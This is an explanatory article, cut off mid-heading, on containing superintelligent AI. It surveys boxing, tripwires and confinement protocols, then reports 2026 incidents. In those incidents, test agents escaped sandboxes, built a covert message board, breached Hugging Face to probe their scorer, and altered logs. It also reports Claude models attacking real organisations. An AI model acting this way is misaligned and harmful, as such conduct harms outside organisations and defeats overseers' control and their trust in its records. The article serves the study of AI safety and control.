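# Containing a superintelligent AI: the main proposals, and why simulating the system does not solve the problem

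## What it means to contain an AI

AI containment, or AI boxing, means running a highly capable AI so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators have chosen. A channel might be a text screen or a single light that signals yes or no. Most writing on the subject concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) use "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, as do most other authors. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses "containment" in a newer sense, for the steps that stop an AI already out of control, chiefly by targeting the infrastructure it runs on. In the older sense, containment means barriers that are in place before anyone starts the program.

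### Why researchers proposed it

People who have just built a very capable AI may not know what it is trying to do. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good aims, since a system with bad aims that understood its situation fairly well could behave well until the tests were over. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) notes that a prudent team will test a system heavily before using it, but that testing a system at or above the human level may itself be unsafe. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly human ability at most mental tasks.) Containment is a way to start testing before anyone knows what the system is trying to do.

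Babcock and colleagues base their account of what the barriers have to stop on the thesis of "basic AI drives". According to this thesis, a capable AI will probably try to keep running, improve itself and gather resources, whatever its makers intended, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Such an AI would have reason to falsify its tests, mislead the researchers, leave dormant copies of itself in the firmware of devices and break into other computers. The thesis may be wrong, but they argue that it would still be useful as a kind of upper bound on how hard the problem could get.

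Containment is meant as a temporary tool for developing AI with two more reliable safety properties. The first is value learning, where the system learns what people value and acts on it. The second is corrigibility, where the system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. An AI with both properties would not need containment. Experience with software suggests that developers will not achieve this on the first attempt, so they need containment for the attempts that fail.

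A second motive for containing an AI is to use it. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) wanted a confinement protocol that would let humanity benefit from a superintelligence while delaying its harmful effects. Researchers who only want to study a system can look inside it and need very little to come out, and the barriers have to hold only until the study ends. If people want to use the system, its box has to repeatedly let out results that they intend to act on.

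### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security researchers faced a version of this problem decades earlier. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except the party that called it. He had in mind a shared computer on which a customer gives private data to a service that somebody else wrote, such as a tax calculator. The service might secretly send the customer's income to its author. Unlike a miscalculation, which leaves the customer with wrong figures as evidence, such a leak generally leaves no sign.

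Lampson identified three kinds of channel through which a service could leak information. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill, whose figures could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels carry information although nobody designed them to.

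The standard example of a covert channel is the load on a shared machine. In the version given in University of North Carolina course notes, a program sends a 1 by computing for a fixed interval and a 0 by sleeping for the same interval. Another user reads the digits by watching the machine slow down and speed up. Other people's work adds noise, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code still gets the message through reliably, though more slowly, as long as the program has any effect on the load, however small.

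His first remedy was total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This would be sufficient, but he judged it "quite impractical" because even reading input or taking turns on the processor involves the supervisor, the program that runs the machine. In his workable version, the customer trusts the supervisor and specifies in advance what the service may send through every legitimate and covert channel. The supervisor enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. If that takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how fast the covert channels leak information.

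Two difficulties remained. A designer has to list the channels before blocking them, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocking them can also make the system less efficient. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seems to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

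Lampson's problem applies imperfectly to AI. It is about secrecy, and it treats the output as safe to give to the caller, who is entitled to it. With a superintelligence, the caller may be the weak point. A customer who reads a tax figure runs little risk, but an operator who reads a long answer from a much cleverer system may end up serving the system's goals. The permitted output is therefore at least as worrying as the covert channels.

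### How the idea reached AI, and Vinge's objection

In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that people could safely examine and use the results of superhuman machines if they held the machines under rules or physical confinement. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, that "confinement is intrinsically impractical."

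Vinge argued by analogy with a person locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's thought take about five minutes on the masters' clock. Vinge called an ordinary mind running this fast weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity, he argued, would differ in kind from a human mind, as a human mind differs from a dog's, and a dog's mind would not reach human insight even if it ran for a thousand years.

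Vinge also doubted the other half of Drexler's suggestion, which was to build rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous models.

The house analogy is persuasive when the prisoner thinks without interruption and the masters ask for advice and follow it. If any of these conditions is weakened, so is the conclusion. Halting the machine after each message takes away its extra time to think, though not whatever skill it already has. Limiting its reply to one bit leaves little room for advice. The analogy therefore makes a strong case against the kind of box most people would want, one that gives detailed advice to people who trust it, but it does not establish that every box fails.

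Later work mostly agreed with Vinge about the long term but still saw confinement as useful in the short term. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed confining AI systems to a leakproof simulated world. Yampolskiy responded by defining an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", following Lampson's model. In the opening of his paper, as reprinted in IAI's *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time". Babcock and colleagues cite Vinge and agree with him about the long term.

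Researchers still propose containment. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes running many superintelligences in separate boxes. It excludes the physical design of the boxes, including their defences against stray signals, and concedes that more boxes increase the chance that at least one fails.

### Bostrom's taxonomy

The usual map of the field comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It divides methods of controlling an AI into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do. Motivation selection shapes what it wants, for example by programming in ethical principles or by giving it a procedure for working out better ones. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, summarise the scheme, with four methods under capability control:

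- Boxing restricts the AI's contact with the world, either physically (no robot arms, no radio) or by limiting the information that flows in and out.
- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation pays, for instance through a stream of reward tokens that humans control.
- Stunting runs the AI on slow hardware or feeds it limited data.
- Tripwires are checks that shut the system down when it crosses some line in its behaviour, its abilities or its internal processing.

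Bostrom found weaknesses in all four, and a chapter summary from IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, reports the main ones. Any interaction with a human compromises a box's isolation. An AI working for rewards may come to distrust the people who give them. A system that is stunted too much is just another unintelligent program, but one that is stunted too little may overcome the handicap, perhaps by inferring far more from narrow data than its makers expected. A tripwire can fail in a way nobody foresaw, and developers may lose patience with one that keeps stopping their work. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) adds that the people monitoring an AI may not know what to look for, especially if it wants to avoid detection.

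*Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading group notes on the book, makes the broader complaint that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that somebody less careful will sooner or later build one without them. The notes allow that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could do enough useful work to help make the situation more stable. That reply depends on how much useful work an AI can do while contained.

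### Two meanings of "simulation"

"Simulation" has two senses in this literature that are easy to confuse. In a simulated world, operators run the actual AI inside a software environment and watch what it does. In a predictive simulation, they run a copy or model of the AI, together with a model of its surroundings, to learn what it would do before they allow it to act.

A simulated world is like a flight simulator, which puts a real pilot in a false environment. It fails if the AI recognizes the simulation or manages to act outside it. A predictive simulation is more like a weather forecast, which models a storm without creating one. It fails if the model is wrong or takes too long to be useful.

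The line between simulating an AI and containing it can blur, because running an exact copy of a program is the same as running the program. Unlike a simulated storm, which has none of a real storm's physical effects, a faithful copy of a superintelligence can do everything the original can. A predictive simulation differs from containment in its purpose, which is to forecast what the original will do outside.

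The distinction matters because the strongest claim against containment is about predicting what the AI will do. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that strict containment requires simulating the AI's program on an input that may be as complex as the state of the world, and that such a simulation is impossible both in theory and in practice.

### Programs, universal machines and the halting problem

Their argument uses a few ideas from the theory of computation. A program is a finite list of instructions that takes an input and either finishes with a result or runs for ever. A universal machine takes a description of any program, along with that program's input, and produces whatever the program would have produced. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked of a whole family of inputs, such as whether a given number is prime. It is decidable if a single algorithm always finishes with the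 correct answer, and otherwise it is undecidable. The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing and, independently, Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that it is undecidable. No method can therefore settle the question for every program, though many programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints a word and ends or one that repeats a single step for ever. Even a short program can be harder to judge. For example, one that searches for an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors halts only if such a number exists. Alfonseca and colleagues use the undecidability of the halting problem to argue that whether a program will harm people is undecidable too.

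### Three questions for every proposal

Containment proposals use very different mechanisms, but one can compare them by what each assumes, what it still lets out, and how much usefulness it gives up. For example, *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a layer of software between an AI and its surroundings, with a mathematical proof that only permitted actions can pass through.

The proof assumes that the formal description matches the running code and that the AI can act only through the layer. If both assumptions hold, the guarantee does not weaken as the AI becomes more capable. The layer still lets through every permitted action and whatever the AI puts into its answers, and the method does not address whether those answers are true or whether people can resist being persuaded by them. The set of permitted actions must also be narrow, because if the AI can issue general commands to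 a computer, the guarantee excludes almost nothing.

The second and third questions are in tension. Alfonseca and colleagues give the extreme case of a superintelligence sealed in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Its builders would then lose the benefits they built it for. Because of this tension, Babcock and colleagues divide containment into light, medium and heavy grades, and propose that developers choose among them by analysing the risk at each.

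## An isolated machine: confinement protocols on paper

The simplest container is a computer with an air gap, meaning it has no network connection to anything outside. Researchers have taken two approaches to working out what else such a machine would need. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy assumes a superintelligence that might outwit anybody who talks to it, and concentrates on limiting what it can tell people. Babcock and colleagues, in papers from 2016 and 2017, focus on how to test an AI whose abilities nobody knows yet and trust the results.

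### Yampolskiy's protocol

*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) summarises the earlier protocol, which begins by defining the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI in an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless a "confinement authority" has approved the exchange. The protocol defines escape as getting round this restriction.

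An AI can escape in this sense without copying itself to another computer, since a single unauthorised message is enough. The word "exchange" covers information going in either direction, while Lampson was concerned only with information getting out. Confinement therefore also fails if the AI learns about the outside world through an unapproved channel.

The protocol grades communication with the AI by how much information passes. One strict variant permits only "safe questions". A safe question has a fixed set of possible answers, and a human could verify the answer without the AI's help. The standard example is a scientist with two potential cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first. If the AI picks the wrong one, humanity still gets the cure about three years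 later.

Suppose exactly one of the two cures works. A scientist who picks by coin toss needs three years half the time and six years the other half, or four and a half on average. An honest, well-informed AI would reduce that to three years, while a hostile one that knew the truth could raise it to six by always naming the wrong cure. Yampolskiy and Fox write that the AI's help affects only the speed of progress and not the outcome. The scientist does find the cure either way, but more patients die if it takes longer. Still, the harm has a limit, which people can calculate before they ask the AI.

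One reason for restricting the answers so tightly is that an open-ended reply gives a clever system room to influence whoever reads it, while one bit per option leaves hardly any room for a hidden message. The other reason, which probably matters more, is that a human devised both cures, so neither can be a trick. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one entry in a list of a million. If people wrote the list and can check any entry on it, the AI has only chosen among human ideas. But the small size of the answers gives much less protection if they spell out something the AI invented.

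A group of experts on the AI's design and its confinement environment would review each question before anyone put it to the AI. Yampolskiy and Fox expect this review to reduce the risk while the AI is still below the human level. They do not claim that it makes a question safe, because an AI above that level could outwit the reviewers.

The protocol gives the AI no way to earn its release. All supervision, maintenance and questioning go through simple, unintelligent programs that cannot free it, partly for fear that a superintelligence could talk any human gatekeeper into letting it go. Yampolskiy and Fox's arguments imply that good behaviour in the box, however long it lasted, would never justify release. They argue that an AI able to fake a benevolent character would do even better for itself than one that really had it. Once its skill at deception exceeds people's ability to detect it,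 the appearance of good character does more harm than good. They also see no reason to expect good values to come with intelligence, since a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal and would normally protect that goal from change.

### Testing an AI that nobody understands yet

*The AGI Containment Problem* starts with a less sinister example, in which developers train an AI to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. The AI is about as capable as one of the smartest humans. Human players have found bugs in Mario games that let them skip levels and even run their own code. With such a bug, a player can set the score to 2³¹ − 1 (a little over two billion), the largest number its four-byte field can hold.

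To the AI, these bugs would be as much a part of its world as jumping. If the software that reports the score could hold bigger numbers, the AI would also have a reason to look for flaws in the computer running the game. It might break out of a restricted environment twice, receive a vastly higher score each time, and end up running code on an ordinary server. It might then discover the internet and other copies of Mario with low scores, all without anyone having given it a hostile goal.

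As the example suggests, an AI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for. It will probably also want to control the test environment, which would give it information and leverage.

Babcock and colleagues sort the threats by what the AI is good at. An AI that plans well and finds security flaws might break the software around it. One that is good at technological research might find physical channels its makers had not thought of, and one skilled at social manipulation would target the staff. If these abilities grow slowly, developers can learn about them by experiment. But if the AI can improve itself and each improvement helps it find the next, there may be little time for experiments, and self-modification becomes the main thing to watch.

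People outside the box are also a threat. An employee might release the AI on purpose for ideological reasons. A laboratory with a working prototype is likely to attract spies, who could weaken its security from outside. The high stakes put staff under stress, which makes them more prone to mistakes.

### What a container has to do

In these papers a container is an addition or change to the software on which the AI runs. Ideally it would make the AI behave like a mathematical function, which always gives the same output for the same input and has no other effects. *The AGI Containment Problem* breaks this ideal down into six requirements:

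- The AI has no inputs or outputs that its developers did not intend. This excludes the internet, and also less obvious sources such as deleted files that remain on a disk.
- It has no direct control over its log files or over what a debugger displays, so a programmer who inspects it sees the computation that really took place.
- Reliable checks shut it down if it seems to be malfunctioning, and it can neither remove these checks nor study them in detail.
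- Developers can repeat a run on the same inputs and get the same result. Any randomness comes from a seed, a starting number that they choose.
- After a test they can restore the hardware to its original state. The AI must therefore never have the kind of access that would let it rewrite firmware, the software built into devices.
- Experiments that share hardware, or that run at the same time, cannot communicate with each other.

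About half of this list concerns whether the developers can trust what they see, rather than keeping the AI in. Babcock and colleagues think an air gap is insufficient mainly because it doesn't secure that trust. An AI on a disconnected machine can still produce a false log, disable its own monitoring or carry something over from one test to the next. Air gaps are also harder to maintain than they sound, since developers may connect the machine to get around a technical problem.

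No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. According to the 2017 guidelines, every major sandboxing and virtualisation product the team examined had critical vulnerabilities that were discovered in the previous two years. (Virtualisation runs one operating system inside another, so the inner one has limited control of the hardware.) Babcock and colleagues saw no reason to think any of these products could contain a smarter-than-human intelligence.

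The proposed confinement protocols combine several kinds of mechanism, so that one flaw does not open the whole system. If each of three layers stopped nine attempts in ten, and the layers failed independently, only one attempt in a thousand would get through all three. If the layers shared a weakness, the figure could be as bad as one in ten. With a superintelligence, the layers might not fail independently, because whatever lets it defeat one layer may help it defeat the next.

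### Tripwires and resets

Layers of confinement are more useful if somebody notices when the first one fails. Tripwires alert developers to an escape attempt, so even a failed attempt can lead them to halt the system before it gets any further. Without tripwires, an AI could try repeatedly and build on each partial success.

Babcock and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tripwires. Technical tripwires monitor how a program runs, for instance whether it has modified itself or is executing code where it should not. Semantic tripwires monitor the content of the AI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A semantic tripwire would catch more of what people fear, but building one requires detailed knowledge of how the AI represents its thoughts. In 2017 the team judged that nobody could design one yet because most of the relevant algorithms did not exist. They recommended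 work on technical tripwires.

Both kinds have to stay hidden from the AI, even if it can read its own memory, or it could study them and find a way around them. They also have to be credible to the staff, who may ignore or switch off an alarm that seems to go off for no reason. Suppose a team carries out a thousand test runs, one of them dangerous. A tripwire catches the dangerous run but also goes off in one harmless run in a hundred. The team will get about eleven alarms, ten of them false, and may well have stopped taking them seriously before the real one comes. A less sensitive tripwire would produce fewer false alarms but might miss the dangerous run.

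An alarm report is itself a way for the AI to reach people, so Babcock and colleagues suggest that a tripwire might have to censor the details of what set it off. This protects the staff from a planted message but makes it harder for them to tell a false alarm from a real one.

A reset after each test removes anything the AI may have left in the hardware. If runs are also repeatable, developers can add more instruments and observe the same suspicious behaviour again. Resets also stop the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs, but they prevent it from keeping useful experience too, except through channels the developers have deliberately provided.

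### Weighing security against usefulness

The three grades of containment that Babcock and colleagues propose differ chiefly in the burden they place on developers. Light containment, which includes firewalls, virtualisation and ordinary sandboxes, takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library. Medium containment, such as specialised hardware or independent real-time supervision that the team tests with drills, noticeably slows the work but keeps development costs within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment uses measures that developers have strong theoretical reasons to trust even against a superintelligence, such as allowing only a handful of yes-or-no questions, housing the AI in a very inaccessible data centre, or running it under encryption.

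*The AGI Containment Problem* judged light containment sufficient for the research of its day but unlikely to suffice for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. Light measures are particularly useful to teams that do not expect a breakthrough, because the measures need to hold an AI only until somebody notices that one has happened. Most earlier proposals had skipped these for heavy measures. Babcock and colleagues call this sensible, given how easily people misjudge such risks, but doubt that researchers will accept the handicaps. A container that is too awkward may even reduce security, if a frustrated researcher breaks a critical part of it to get work done.

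The same conflict affects what the AI may read. Information about the researchers, psychology, negotiation, or the AI's own hardware and software might help it evade containment. Developers have an advantage over people who guard ordinary computer systems, because they control everything the contained AI learns from. People disagree about how much this helps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has speculated that a superintelligence could work out much about the world from very little data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation.

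Restricting what the AI reads also hinders value learning, which containment should help developers achieve. An AI needs information about people's preferences to learn what they want, and it would need the same information to manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues leave open whether some selection of data could be adequate for value learning but inadequate for manipulation, and they expect value learning to weaken any defence that relies on hiding information.

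### Asking for a drug candidate

To see how the two designs differ, suppose a laboratory wants a contained AI to help it find a new drug.

Under Yampolskiy's safe questions, the chemists must already have some candidate drugs. They submit two, with the relevant data, and ask which to develop first. The expert group examines the question before the AI receives it, and the AI returns one bit per candidate. The chemists then develop and test the chosen drug just as they would without the AI, and if it fails they turn to the other. No one has to trust the AI, but the laboratory gets no drug it had not already thought of.

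The developers decide what data to supply to a container of the kind Babcock and colleagues describe. For this task, it is fairly easy to restrict what the AI reads, since chemistry requires little information about the staff or about psychology. The developers also have to set the policy on what the AI may output, because the container only enforces it. If they think the AI has modest ability, they might let it propose a complete molecule and explain its reasoning. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggests that an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations, and that above a still higher level even its log files need careful handling.

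Tripwires monitor the AI while it works. Afterwards, the developers can examine protected logs and repeat the run with more instruments. These checks show whether the AI did what it appeared to do, but chemists and clinical trials have to establish whether the molecule is safe, and trials can miss an effect that nobody thought to look for. Yampolskiy's restriction avoids this danger because the AI designs nothing.

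The two designs are compatible. A team could run its AI in a well-made container and let out only answers to safe questions, and Babcock and colleagues list such questions among their heavy measures. But a good container would not make a freely designed molecule safer to use, and limiting the questions would not protect the machine from tampering.

### Leaks, people and lost benefits

An air gap never isolates a machine completely because, as Yampolskiy and Fox concede, a running computer always has some physical effect on its surroundings. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that even strictly limiting how much information gets out need not limit the harm it does. All these papers respond by giving up on perfection. Yampolskiy and Fox call boxing a stopgap that might fail against any superintelligence, and Babcock and colleagues aim only to get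 very close to perfect security.

The dependence on people is harder to reduce. Yampolskiy's simple programs cannot release the AI, but the people who maintain those programs can replace them with ones that can. The AI could trick these people gradually. After a hundred safe questions have produced good answers, somebody will propose allowing a slightly longer answer, and the case for it will look reasonable. Babcock and colleagues point out that very few people need to deal with the AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully, but they admit that those people would face extremely clever trickery. Better engineering, such as an operating system with a mathematical proof of correctness, would remove some flaws in the machine but would not reduce the dependence on people.

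Turchin (2021) takes the idea of layers furthest, in an idealised model of the best possible box that borrows from the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. Its first levels of defence are a fail-safe design for the AI and limits on its capabilities. The comparison with nuclear plants is limited because an AI, unlike a reactor, could look for weaknesses in its containment. Turchin presents confinement as an addition to other safety measures, and claims only that effective confinement can stop some treacherous AIs.

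Another criticism is that the designs are not yet specific enough to judge. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of AGI containment, finds the language for describing such systems too undeveloped for practical use. This criticism seems fair when applied to the broader requirements. For example, a rule against unintended channels gives an engineer no way to tell when the list of channels is complete, a problem Lampson already faced in 1973. The criticism is less fair when applied to the requirements for repeatable runs and protected logs, which a team can test on existing software.

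The cure example shows how much usefulness people give up by asking only safe questions. The answers can keep a laboratory from pursuing a mistaken approach, but people mostly hope a superintelligence will give them ideas they have not had. In *Security Solutions for Intelligent and Complex Systems*, Armstrong and Yampolskiy (2017) set a more modest standard, asking whether confinement can lower the risk enough that running a superintelligence in a box would be permissible when running it free would not be. A box can meet that standard and still waste most of the AI's abilities, but its owners would then be under constant pressure to relax the restrictions.

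### The next developer

Even a perfect box restrains only the AI inside it. If one laboratory contains its superintelligence and a rival releases another, the first laboratory's precautions do little to protect anyone. The chance that every AI stays contained falls as the number of projects grows. If ten laboratories each had an independent 95 per cent chance of containing their AI, the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 60 per cent. That figure also assumes that no other laboratory builds a superintelligence without trying to contain it.

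Babcock and colleagues expect heavy containment to be infeasible in a race, because any team that applied it would fall behind. The teams most likely to reach superintelligence first would then be those with the weakest containment. A team that did contain a superintelligence might also speed up its rivals, by showing that one can be built and giving spies a system to steal.

Babcock and colleagues want to make containment easy to adopt. They propose that developers publish working containers with source code and documentation, test them with the tools that researchers already use, and start early enough to influence technical standards. If a container is as easy to use as a software library, a team gives up little by using it. This is a good answer for light containment and a partial one for medium containment. It does not extend to heavy measures, which are burdensome by definition and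 are the only ones that Babcock and colleagues think might hold a superintelligence. A rule that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage, but governments would have to impose it.

Yampolskiy, who hoped only to buy researchers time, replies that delay has value in itself. In many of the scenarios that worry these researchers, people get no second chance once a dangerous AI escapes. A team that confines one for a year can spend that year studying it, repeating tests and correcting mistakes, which it could not do after an escape. Even a box that eventually fails may therefore have been worth building.

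The value of the delay depends on how far behind the nearest rival is and whether that rival also uses a box. A year of containment gains the world a full year if the rival is five years behind, but only about three months if the rival is three months behind and uses no box. Yampolskiy (2022) has since argued, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. If he is right, the permanent solution that confinement was meant to allow time for may not exist, at least in the form of complete control. People could still use the time to look for partial control or to decide not to build such systems.

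## Laboratory test environments in 2026

The protocols described so far are meant for a superintelligence or something close to it. Laboratories today test weaker systems in simpler containers. These systems are agents, language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. They usually run in a sandbox, a software environment with limited access to files, networks and other programs. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations outside the test environment.

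### What OpenAI's environment had to prevent

The OpenAI case began with ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous activity in its products. That left the test environment as the main protection for everyone else.

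OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 lists the risks that the environment's controls addressed: uncontrolled traffic to the outside, contact with forbidden destinations, and network activity that staff could not see or trace to a particular run. Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate with each other.

However, agents often need to install software packages. OpenAI did not want the containers to contact public sites, so it ran an internal package service, Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet for many containers. Some workloads also had a web cache with controlled access to online content, but in July the package service was the main route to the internet. This arrangement was safe only if the agents used the service just for packages, or if its software had no flaw they could find.

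### From the first note to the shutdown

Neither condition held, and the problems began in training runs well before the July tests. On 12 May an agent that needed an unavailable file left a note on the package service, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. They didn't need a security flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login. By 26 May agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service.

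OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
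- On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package service and it went down. Responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the flaw they knew about, and let the security evaluations resume on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Other people in the company had known for weeks.

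The rebuild wiped the message board, but the research model behind most of the later activity had trained while the board and the internet access existed. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of its training runs. On 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board. The hardware resets that Babcock and colleagues recommend do not address what a model learns while training in a faulty environment.

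On 10 July an agent found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. Over the next three days agents used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of the company's production workers and download four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

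Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Meanwhile, the agents had returned to OpenAI's internal systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI stopped the evaluation after an alert that day, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. This was nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw forbidden internet access, and twelve days after the agents had regained it.

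### Why 700 agents joined the attack

OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' messages and reasoning. Their METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

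Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had a very large budget for reasoning and rarely gave up. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings.

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions online. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks, but some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got the flags. The agents broke into another company to get around this check. OpenAI's version did not include it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

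This closely resembles the Super Mario example from 2016, in which an AI with no hostile goal breaks out to get a higher score. Nobody had given OpenAI's agents a hostile goal either. Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But METR found that over 90 per cent of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. One agent hesitated because it had no authorisation to touch Hugging Face's systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO".

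The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. All the alterations were small, obvious tests of whether the method worked. When the agents explained them, they said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different runs, but METR's gives reason to take seriously the old requirement that a contained AI should have no control over its logs.

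METR acknowledges limits to its account. OpenAI set the dates under study and could redact non-public information, and the two organizations agreed to leave out the safeguards and planned remedies. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the analysis. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in that analysis but are not confident they would have caught it.

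### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut its research containers off from the package service, which it later removed from that environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI's new design allows for the failure of any single component. Risky code must run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, behind two independent layers of network control. High-risk workloads are barred from reaching the internet, even through another service that has a connection, although specific workflows can use a cache of online material. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that containers can still reach, and adding tripwires that use decoys.

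Some of the changes concern staff. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that people who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the staff on call had let a suspicious run continue.

OpenAI also now requires automatic monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The rule covers all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The July evaluations had no such monitor. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this sort of behaviour, so the claim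 is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar kind.

In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. This suggests that much had depended on the model's conduct. The effect is large for such a simple measure, but a hundredfold cut in 700 attackers would still leave seven, and in July a single agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others.

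The changes did not end the problem. In late September OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after an agent had reached an outside chatbot, according to Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment run by another company and then gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

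The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was doing an exercise that required it to break into computers to find hidden information. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Claude came across real systems and mistook them for part of the exercise. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day, and notified the organisations on 27 July.

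The mistake differs from the one at OpenAI, where many agents knew they had left their task. A model that believes everything it can reach is part of the exercise may attack a stranger's computer while trying to follow its instructions. Good intentions offer little protection against this, so the operators have to make sure the model can reach only systems that belong to the exercise.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six were involved in the incidents, or about one in 23,500. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The low rate is only modestly reassuring, because laboratories run so many of these tests that rare failures will keep occurring.

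### The UK institute's open-internet runs

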